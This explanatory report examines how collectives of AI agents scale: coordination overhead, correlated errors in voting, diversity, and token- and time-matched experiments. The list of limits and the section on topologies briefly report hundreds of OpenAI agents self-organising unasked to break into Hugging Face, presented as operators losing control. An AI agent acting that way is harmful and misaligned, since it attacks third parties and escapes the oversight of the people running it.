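# How far collectives of AI agents can grow, and what limits them

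## What is a collective AI system, and what could limit its growth?

A collective AI system (a "collective") is a set of AI agents that work on a common task and affect one another's work. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. A collective may have two members or thousands. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, states on its *Agent Swarm* product page that one coordinating agent can direct up to 300 others. In September 2026, on the order of 10,000 agents worked at once on an old open question about the motion of fluids, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

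Both figures come from the companies themselves. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of such systems, rates the evidence for Kimi's 300 agents as "medium-high" because it comes from a blog post and product material. It rates the evidence for an earlier Kimi version with up to 100 agents, which is described in a technical report, as "high". An ordinary run may use far fewer agents than either figure.

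### Agents and the ways to join them

The word "agent" had no settled meaning for decades. Willison, who had once collected 211 definitions from the public, defines an agent in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request for an action, such as a web search. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or a stopping point. Willison deliberately left out the words "set by a user" because the goal can come from another model, as it often does in a collective. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* also distinguishes agents, which direct their own steps, from workflows, in which programmers fix the steps in code beforehand.

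Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the number of tokens a run uses is a convenient measure of its computation. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's loop as a recursion. At step *t* the model chooses an action *a*ₜ based on the history *h*ₜ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ. The next history is *h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), the old history with the latest action and observation added at the end. On a long task the history outgrows the context window, and the system has to cut it. Adding a second agent adds a second context window. Anthropic gives this as one reason for designing its research tool so that several agents search in parallel, each with its own window, and condense what they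 find for a lead agent.

Kim and colleagues describe a system by its set of agents, the environment they share, the topology (the pattern of who can communicate with whom) and the policy for combining results and deciding when to stop. In the simplest topology, the agents don't communicate. They work independently on the same problem or on separate parts of it, and a selector then picks the best answer, counts votes or joins the pieces. For example, a software team might have several copies of a model look for security holes in the same code and flag the code if any copy finds one. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues removed the selector and just concatenated the outputs, so any gain could come only from the parallel search.

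In a second arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *SwarmBench*, a test of how well models do this job. At each step, the orchestrator looks at the state of the run and may create a new worker, specifying its role, underlying model, tools and starting text. The number of workers is not fixed in advance. They run at the same time and report back to the orchestrator. In Moonshot's system, each worker keeps its own notes and passes on only its key conclusions, so that the orchestrator's context window doesn't fill up.

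Agents can also work as peers and exchange messages directly. When they choose their own sub-tasks and have no orchestrator, they form a self-organised collective. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents formed one without being asked, sorting themselves into teams and dividing up the work of breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A problem with peer exchange is that the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950, whereas an orchestrator needs only one link to each worker.

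The largest systems often mix these patterns. In the run of 10,000, agents could message others in their own group, and OpenAI used a separate tool to collect useful insights from each group and share them with others. Mixing patterns increases coordination overhead. Compared with one agent working alone, Kim and colleagues measured an overhead of 58% for independent attempts, 263% for peers, 285% for an orchestrator with workers, and 515% for an orchestrator whose workers could also talk among themselves.

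### Collective intelligence and the example of the company

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems by combining the work of its members. A group can have some of this ability and still do worse than its best member working alone.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described collective superintelligence as one of three ways a system could far surpass the human mind. The EA Forum entries *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence* condense his definitions. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across a wide range of general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks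 on a different level from humans, roughly as humans do from other animals. *Superintelligence 5*, notes for an online reading group on the book, adds that a collective superintelligence can be improved by adding members or organising them better, and that it does best on work that can be split into parts and done in parallel.

The company is the standard example of a limited collective intelligence. AISafety.info, an educational site, points out that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, which no one person could do, because the work can be divided into tasks that individual people can do. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, so a company lacks speed superintelligence. It also lacks quality superintelligence, since ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to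 discover general relativity, while Einstein succeeded. A company isn't a collective superintelligence by Bostrom's definition either, because he reserves that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present human groups.

Companies are also slow compared with the people in them. The reading-group notes give the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can react immediately, but any intelligence the organisation as a whole contributes comes from procedures and incentives developed beforehand, perhaps over months or years.

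Those notes also argue that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well. Someone who thinks ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. One objection is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but according to the notes, a single fast system could also vary its approach between attempts. The argument seems right in principle, though it assumes that somebody can build the fast system, and adding agents may be easier.

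It is uncertain how far the example of the company applies to AI. Developers can copy a digital mind as often as they like. Bostrom expected that the copies could share goals and, in some designs, memories, whereas employees cannot share either to the same degree.

### What it means for a collective to grow

There are three ways to use more computation on a problem. The first is to use a larger model, which has more parameters, so each token takes more computation and is ideally more useful. The second is to have the same model think longer by writing more reasoning tokens before it answers, an approach that became popular with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The model writes these tokens one at a time, so longer thinking takes more time. The third is to run more agents, which generate the extra tokens in parallel. Moonshot calls using bigger models vertical scaling and using more agents horizontal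 scaling.

Developers usually combine all three, which makes their results hard to interpret. If a thousand copies of a new and stronger model think at length and solve a hard problem, the success alone does not show how much using a thousand copies helped. A matched comparison tests one agent against several, giving both sides the same amount of tokens, money or time. The result can depend heavily on which of these is matched. Moonshot advertises that its collective finishes about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, but says on the same page that such tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary ones. A comparison matched on time would therefore favour the collective, while one matched on money might not.

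A collective can grow in capability or in reach. Capability is how hard a problem it can solve, given enough time. Reach is how many tasks, places and resources it can manage at once. (Bostrom uses "reach" differently, for the kinds of task to which a form of superintelligence is suited.) The smartphone mostly illustrates capability, and the coffee shops mostly illustrate reach. When Moonshot's system sends out 300 agents to list the leading creators in 100 categories of YouTube video, each agent does something that one agent could do alone, and the collective gains reach. A collective would gain capability if it could find a proof that no single agent could find in any amount of time. Speed falls between the two, and can turn into capability when a deadline makes a slow answer useless.

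### Five candidate limits

Five things could stop a collective from growing, or make further growth not worth having.

- Coordination cost is the time or tokens that agents spend on one another instead of on the task. In a test with 50 agents in the video game Minecraft, four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat, as Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* recounts.
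- Information goes missing between the parts, because an agent has to compress what it knows into a message and the receiver sees only the message. Gao and colleagues, who had a language model grade the orchestrators' work, found lower scores for combining results than for dividing the task or delegating the pieces.
- Agents may fail to agree, or may agree on something false. At the software company Cursor, planning agents that knew of one another's work still blocked each other with competing edits, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.
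- Loss of control can happen inside a collective, where part of a superior's intention drops out each time an instruction passes down a level (control loss), or it can happen to the people who run it. Of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face affair about 700 joined the attack, by the count in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm*.
- Physical delay sets a floor under everything else. Latency, the time between a request or signal and its result, does not shrink because more agents are waiting, and an experiment that takes a week still takes a week.

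Easing one of these limits tends to worsen another. Longer messages preserve more information but take more work to write and read. An orchestrator reduces the number of links between agents, but it adds a level at which findings and intentions can be lost or distorted, and every result has to pass through a single context window.

### Useful size and capability

A collective can reach its useful size long before it reaches the limit of its capability. Its useful size is the number of agents beyond which another agent adds too little to justify running it. A limit on capability means there are problems the collective cannot solve at any size. Suppose 20 agents solve 60 of 100 problems, and 200 agents solve 61. The useful size is then about 20. If 20 agents using a better model later replace the original 20 and solve 90 problems, the collective's capability has risen by half, but its useful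 size has not changed.

A result similar to the first half of this example appears in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Understanding AI reports that the biggest gain came between one agent and ten, and that groups of 10 or 30 caught up with a group of 100 once they had more time. Such a result helps show how many agents are worth paying for on that kind of task, but it doesn't limit what ten agents might do with a stronger model. It also has almost no effect on reach, since a company that finds ten agents to be the right number for one task can run a thousand groups of ten on a thousand tasks.

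Conversely, each extra physicist might complete more of the routine calculations, so the team's useful size would have no obvious limit, but the team might still never arrive at general relativity.

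## When does a group do better than its best member?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest mathematical argument for group decisions in 1785. In it, a jury chooses between two verdicts, one of which is correct. Each juror has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the votes are independent, so knowing that one juror was right gives no clue about the others. Under these conditions, a larger jury (with an odd number of members) is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows.

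If three jurors are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, because there are three ways to choose the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such jurors, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least 51 of them happen to make the same mistake.

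In Condorcet's jury everyone is equally good, so beating the average member is the same as beating the best one. When abilities differ, the majority can do worse than the best member. If one juror is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the jury would do better to let the expert decide. It would take about 40 independent jurors at 60% to match the expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable, since new members may be worse than the existing ones. Giving the expert more votes solves the problem only if somebody knows who the expert is.

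### Correlated errors

The assumption that votes are independent is hard to satisfy. Jurors who never speak to each other can still err together if they all heard the same lying witness. A secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, but shared evidence, concepts and methods still make the votes correlate. Copies of one language model share far more, because they have the same parameters and training, and often the same instructions.

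Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two voters' being right. It is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together. The share of *n* voters who are right then has the variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), a formula that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses to show why adding agents doesn't make a vote ever more reliable. For independent voters the last factor is 1. So *n* correlated voters carry only as much information as

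*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces this result to work on juries by Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992). As *n* grows, the effective number of voters approaches 1/*ρ* and stops there.

| Voters | Effective voters at *ρ* = 0.05 | at *ρ* = 0.2 | at *ρ* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
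| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand voters count for about five independent ones, and the first ten provide most of that. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates the accuracy of a correlated majority by putting the effective number of voters into the formula for independent ones. For voters who are right 60% of the time, five effective votes give about 68% accuracy, and no number of these voters would match the 90% expert at this correlation.

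The correlation can stay high even when the models come from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate logically. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and their majority was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than nine independent judges would have been. By the formula above, 2.2 effective votes from nine judges implies a correlation of nearly 0.4, and a panel of any size with that correlation would be worth fewer than three independent votes.

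The problem also seems to get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Part of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error if the key is wrong.

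Whether voting helps therefore depends on the voters. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three automatic methods classified speakers at city council meetings, and between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were shared with neither of the others. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any one of them. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 15 language models answered 305 multiple-choice questions, and their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On questions that several models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

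Manrique and colleagues attribute the loss to these shared errors. Unequal ability must also play a part, because the weakest model scored only 57.7% and its vote counted as much as the strongest model's. They also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the collective "knows" the answer but can't find it by voting. The 98.4% is weak evidence for this, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

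### Copies of one model

A model that is right 60% of the time overall doesn't have a 60% chance on every question. It may almost always get one question right and almost always get another wrong, and running more copies doesn't change either chance. The same average can therefore lead to very different results when many copies vote. Consider 100 yes-or-no questions:

- If the model is right 70% of the time on 80 questions and 20% of the time on the other 20, a large vote gets the 80 questions right. The collective scores 80%.
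- If it is right 90% of the time on 50 questions and 30% of the time on the other 50, a large vote gets only the first 50 right. The collective scores 50%, ten points less than a single copy.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* proves that, in general, a large vote among copies of a model scores the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. The effective number of voters measures how much the vote varies, so it doesn't capture this share. In the second example, the correlation is 0.375, from which the approximation above would predict a score of about 63%.

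Jury theorists had reached much the same conclusion about people. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, objected that Condorcet's theorem assumes the votes have nothing in common beyond their dependence on whether the defendant is guilty. Jurors in a courtroom also share the evidence, and if it is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Adding jurors therefore can't make the jury more reliable than its evidence. Copies of a model are limited in the same way by what the model learned in training.

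A group of copies of the same model does better than a single copy in two situations. One is when their errors are spread across many different wrong answers. If a model gives the right number 30% of the time, and no single wrong number more than 10% of the time, the right number will win a vote among many copies even though most of the votes are wrong.

A group can also do better than its best member when somebody can check the answers. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, the right answer loses a vote, but ten separate attempts include at least one success 89% of the time. A reliable check, such as a complete set of tests for a program or computer verification of a proof, can then identify the success. Without one, accepting any copy's finding also means accepting every copy's false alarms.

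Developers often try to make copies differ by giving them roles, such as "mathematician" or "critic". *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) gave three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model different roles and 100 school mathematics problems. The similarity in meaning between their written reasoning averaged 0.888, where 1 is the maximum. Roles alone evidently left much of the reasoning alike, though this doesn't prove that the copies make the same errors. A method that gave more weight to unusual reasoning solved 87 of the problems, against 84 for ordinary voting among repeated answers.

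### Diverse solvers and able ones

Condorcet's jurors choose between given answers. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled a search for new ones. Every possible solution has a value, and each solver has its own rule for moving from one solution to a better one until it gets stuck. In a group, when one solver gets stuck, another continues from that point, until no member can find an improvement. A solver's ability is the average value of the solutions it reaches alone.

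Their theorem has four main conditions:

- There are finitely many solutions, and one is the best.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, some solver in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver is abler than all the others.

Hong and Page considered a large number of solvers drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. They concluded that, if the draw and the groups are of suitable sizes, a random group does better than an equally large group of the best solvers in the draw.

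In a large enough draw, the best solver turns up many times, so the group of the best solvers consists entirely of copies of that solver and gets stuck wherever a single copy would. The random group does better because it contains solvers of every kind, and one of them can always make the next improvement. This comparison describes an AI developer who runs a hundred copies of the strongest available model much better than it describes a human committee, since no company can hire the same expert a hundred times.

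Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers searched a ring of 2,000 positions with random values. Each solver looked ahead using three different step lengths between 1 and 12, tried in a particular order, which allows 1,320 different solvers. A group of ten random solvers scored about two points higher, on a scale of 100, than a group of the ten best individual solvers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both results in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that the theorem as printed fails if different solutions can have the same value, and that the corrected version follows almost immediately from its assumptions. The theorem compares a group of solvers with copies of a single solver. It assumes that someone in the group can always improve on any solution but the best, so the group must reach the best one, and that no single solver always reaches it. She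 also argued that randomness rather than diversity explained the simulation's result.

Singer (2019) replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* that selecting solvers at random helps because it brings together different rules, so diversity is still the explanation. Grim and colleagues (2019) tested the simulation on other landscapes in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* and found that the advantage of random groups depended on how random the landscape was. When neighbouring solutions had similar values, a solver's ability carried over better from one problem to another, and groups of the best solvers could outperform random ones.

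Thompson seems right that the theorem gives no general reason to prefer diversity over ability. But its third condition, that somebody else can make progress where the best member gets stuck, is a useful test for a real group. The model also assumes that every solver recognises a better solution on sight. Ten thousand average physicists might meet neither condition, if none of them could take the next step towards general relativity or tell that a colleague had taken it.

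### A general factor in group performance

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists describe this pattern with a general intelligence factor. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern among 699 people working in groups. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores. The factor appeared again in the second study, which had 152 groups of two to five people.

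A group's score on this factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of its members (0.15) and with the intelligence of its smartest member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with the members' average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to score lower (the correlation between the factor and the unevenness of speaking turns was −0.41).

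Other researchers disputed both the factor and its causes. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. It suggested that differences in effort could make scores on separate tasks rise and fall together. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) reported three new studies and attributed about 80% of the differences between groups to the intelligence of their members. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a single factor, and how a group worked together predicted that factor better than its members' skill did. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent replication.

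The factor probably exists in some form, but the role of individual intelligence is still unclear. Even a strong factor would mean only that a group that does better than other groups on one task tends to do better on the next, not that groups beat their best members. If, as claimed, the way members work together matters apart from their ability, developers could improve an AI collective by changing how its agents work together, without training a better model.

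### Identical and mixed groups of agents

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tried to explain with information theory why mixed groups gain more from size. Let *X* be the question, *Y* the right answer and *Z*₁ to *Z*ₙ the agents' outputs. The entropy *H*(*Y* | *X*) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is once the question is known. The useful information in the outputs is the amount by which they reduce this uncertainty, and it can't exceed the uncertainty that was there:

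*I*(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ; *Y* | *X*) ≤ *H*(*Y* | *X*)

This bound holds for any source of information. Taken literally, it implies that no agent can add information about the answer to an arithmetic question, because the question determines the answer and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is zero. The bound becomes useful only if *H* stands for the uncertainty of a solver who can't work out everything that follows from the question, which ordinary entropy doesn't measure.

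For agents that answer in parallel, Yang and colleagues add a second ceiling, the sum of what each output would contribute alone. It assumes the outputs are independent given the question and the right answer. This ceiling rises with every agent added, even an identical one, so it can't explain why adding identical agents stops helping.

The argument for diversity rests on a different result. Yang and colleagues define *K* as the number of effective channels, or sources of evidence that don't repeat one another. If each channel reveals any given piece of evidence with probability *α*, the expected share of uncertainty that remains after *K* channels is at most (1 − *α*)ᴷ. With *α* = 0.3, this bound is 49% for two channels, 24% for four and 6% for eight. The early channels help most, which matches the usual pattern of fast gains followed by slow ones.

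This result assumes that the evidence comes in independent pieces, that together they determine the answer, and that every channel has the same independent chance of revealing each piece. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may depend on one another in more complex ways. The theorem also doesn't prove that identical agents have few channels or that mixed agents have many, so experiments have to establish that.

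They tested three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on seven sets of questions about mathematics, logic, medicine and common sense. Groups of 2 to 16 agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. They compared setups that made the same number of model calls. The table gives average accuracy over the seven sets when the agents voted.

| Group | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy at that size | Best accuracy at any size |
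|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same instructions | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Same model, different roles | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models, same instructions | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models and roles | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

Two agents that differed in both model and role did slightly better than 16 identical ones. Groups of identical agents stopped improving at around four members, and mixed groups at around eight. Debate produced nearly the same pattern, with a best score of 77.4% for fully mixed groups.

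This comparison favors the mixed groups, however, because the scores for identical groups are averages over the three models. A mixed group can beat that average without beating a group made up of the best model. On the logic questions, where the agents in every group had different roles, mixed groups can be compared with the best single-model group of the same size. When agents voted, the mixed groups scored between 1.6 points lower and 4.0 points higher, and four points on this set is about five questions. In debate, mixed groups of four or more were ahead by 5 to 14 points, partly because debate lowered the single-model groups' scores. For example, eight Llama agents with different roles scored 52% by voting and 36% after debating.

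Tests with two of OpenAI's models are harder to interpret. On the same logic questions, GPT-5-mini scored between 0% and 6% with identical instructions and between 35% and 55% with different roles. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the low scores are probably due to answers in the wrong format rather than a lack of diversity. Assigning different roles to GPT-4.1-mini agents raised their score by about 6 points when they voted, but the mixed-role groups got worse as they grew from 2 to 16 agents.

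Yang and colleagues also estimated the number of channels without using the right answers. They turned each agent's reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how many independent directions these lists covered. On a set of science questions, this measure was 1.20 for identical agents that voted and 1.52 for fully mixed ones. Giving copies different roles raised the measure to 1.35 but improved accuracy by only 0.2 points. Mixing models raised the measure less, to 1.25, but improved accuracy by 2.5 points. Evidently, agents can sound different without knowing different things. Diversity among correct lines of reasoning predicted accuracy much better, but measuring it requires the right answers.

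It is uncertain whether the gains would be as large with stronger models. These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than the leading models of 2026. If more accurate models share more of their errors, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found, mixing them should help less.

A well-mixed group can lose its diversity once its members start talking. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that generated ideas together and traced the loss mainly to how the agents interacted, not to the models themselves. Agents in positions of authority, for example, narrowed the range of ideas. Discussion also lets each member learn what the others know. A developer can keep some of this benefit and some of the diversity by having every agent write down its answer before it reads anyone else's.

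## Do more agents solve harder problems or only finish sooner?

The groups compared so far mostly answered short questions. On work that takes hours, such as rebuilding a program or proving a theorem, a collective that beats a single agent may be more capable or only faster. To find out which, an experimenter has to test one agent with as many tokens as the collective used, and also test it with much more time. Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 do both.

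### When both sides have the same tokens

Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing one agent against four kinds of collective, which ranged from independent agents to an orchestrator whose workers could also talk to one another. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every system the same instructions, the same tools and, on average, the same number of tokens for reasoning. The first version of the study, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement of agents and one of four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The current version adds benchmarks for software engineering and command-line work, bringing the total to 260 configurations on six benchmarks.

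On financial analysis, an orchestrator with workers scored 80.8% higher than one agent. This is a relative change, so a rise from 20% to 36% would be an 80% gain. On web browsing, agents working as peers scored 9.2% higher than one agent. On planning in a game, every kind of collective did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. A financial question splits into parts that several agents can look up at the same time. In the planning game, each step depends on the ones before it, so there is little separate work for a second agent, and messages between agents use up tokens that they could otherwise use for thinking.

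Kim and colleagues also looked for a general rule, and found that a collective helps less when a single agent already does well. In their statistical model, with other factors left aside, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at *P* = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 45%. Below that level more agents help, and above it they make the result worse. An agent that already solves most of the tasks leaves little to gain, but the cost of coordination remains.

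The current version offers this threshold as a practical rule for choosing a system, not as a universal law, and the evidence wouldn't support a stronger claim. As Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, the term that produces the threshold is no longer statistically significant after correcting for related results not being independent evidence. The whole model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in scores it was not fitted to. It is better at choosing between arrangements, and picked the best one for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing.

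In a further check, the rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether a collective would beat a single agent. But each case had only 20 tasks, which leaves an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also counted only the best of the four collectives in each case, so the collectives had four chances to win by luck.

Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, which the original study had left out. An agent for an airline, a shop or a telephone company talked to a customer, played by another language model, and had to follow the company's written policy while looking up and changing records. In the collective, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on policy.

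Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. In their main analysis, which used four of the models, the collective scored on average 28 percentage points lower than a single agent (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). The 45% rule predicted a benefit for two combinations of model and company, but the collective scored 13 and 22 points lower in those too. It didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, the main way it was expected to help, and it often ran out of tokens or failed to act.

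Yang and Shi limited the number of tokens the collective could write, basing the limit on a single agent's use. They did not count the tokens that agents read, although a single agent read 57 for every one it wrote. This favoured the collective, which would otherwise have used most of its budget to read the same instructions several times. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the collective at best matched the single agent, and it then used 5.5 times as many tokens as a typical single-agent run.

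Part of the loss comes from a fault in the design. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change a record, it followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a repair but did not rerun the main experiment with it, so a better collective might lose by less. Its agents could still do little in parallel, because the customer gives information one message at a time and only one agent can hold the conversation.

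### When both sides have the same hours

A developer with a deadline may care more about hours than tokens. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) held the time fixed and increased the number of agents. The researchers tested a self-organised collective on ProgramBench, a benchmark that gives agents six hours to rebuild an existing program from scratch without internet access. The score is the share of tests on which the new program behaves like the original. They chose the five hardest of the 200 tasks, including the video tool FFmpeg and the document converter pandoc, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol throughout.

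| Agents | Mean score on five tasks | Score on pandoc | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% | 6 |
| 8 | 20.68% | | 48 |
| 32 | 26.52% | | 192 |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% | 768 |
| 1,024 | | 55.06% | 6,144 |

The last column is the number of agents multiplied by six. If all the agents keep working, the number of tokens they use grows roughly in proportion to that figure, so the largest collective may have used about a thousand times as many tokens as the single agent.

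Eight agents scored little better than one. Going from 8 to 32 agents added nearly six percentage points, and going from 32 to 128 added about two. On pandoc, the first 127 additional agents added 17 points and the next 896 added four.

The effect on speed is easier to see. On pandoc, 128 agents passed more than 30% of the tests by the half-hour check. A group of 32 took an hour to reach that level, and a group of 8 took an hour and a half. A single agent was still below 30% after two hours but finished above it after six. The group of 128 was therefore about three times as fast as the group of 8. But it used up to 64 agent-hours to pass 30%, while the single agent used six at most.

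Zhan and colleagues conclude more broadly that adding agents can extend what AI systems are able to do at all. Their design can't establish this, because every run stopped after six hours. A single agent running for 768 hours might level off at 34% on pandoc, or it might slowly climb past 51%.

In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, a team of 100 agents was far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up with enough extra time, Understanding AI reports. On that kind of task, going from 10 agents to 100 evidently gets the work done sooner. Going from one agent to ten may have a different effect, since the teams that caught up all had at least ten members.

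### One large team or many small ones

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared three ways to use 100 agents: each working alone, all in one team, or in ten separate teams of ten. They counted only the best result from each arrangement. The 12 tasks included speeding up code for graphics chips, turning a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. A program scored every attempt.

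Each agent ran for 12 hours on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Agents on a team shared a forum where they could post what they had tried and how well it had worked. All three arrangements had the same number of agents and ran for the same time, but they did not necessarily use the same number of tokens.

Wang and colleagues compared one team of 100 agents with ten teams of ten on four of the tasks, and the ten teams scored 8% to 30% higher on all four. On two of them, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. The ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average across all 12. The difference was largest on tasks where a lone agent rarely succeeded. On the proof task, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best team scored 54.8.

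A simple piece of statistics explains much of this. Suppose that the scores of independent attempts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The expected best of *N* attempts is then

*μ* + *σ* × *a*_N

where *a*_N is the expected largest of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred, and for large *N* it grows only as √(2 ln *N*). Each team counts as one attempt, however many members it has.

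On a task about classifying the points of a network, one agent had a mean score of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives these predictions for 100 agents:

- 100 separate agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 81.7
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92.1

The teams had a predicted advantage of 13% and a measured advantage of 17%. A single team of 100 makes one attempt, so its expected score is its own mean. That mean would have to be about 92 to match the ten teams.

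The formula also shows when teams should outperform separate agents. Forming ten teams instead of running 100 separate agents lowers *a*_N from 2.51 to 1.54. If team and agent scores vary equally, the teams do better when working together raises the mean score by more than about one standard deviation. The model correctly predicted whether ten teams would beat 100 agents on nine of the 12 tasks. Its predictions were poor where many attempts failed or where scores clustered just below a maximum.

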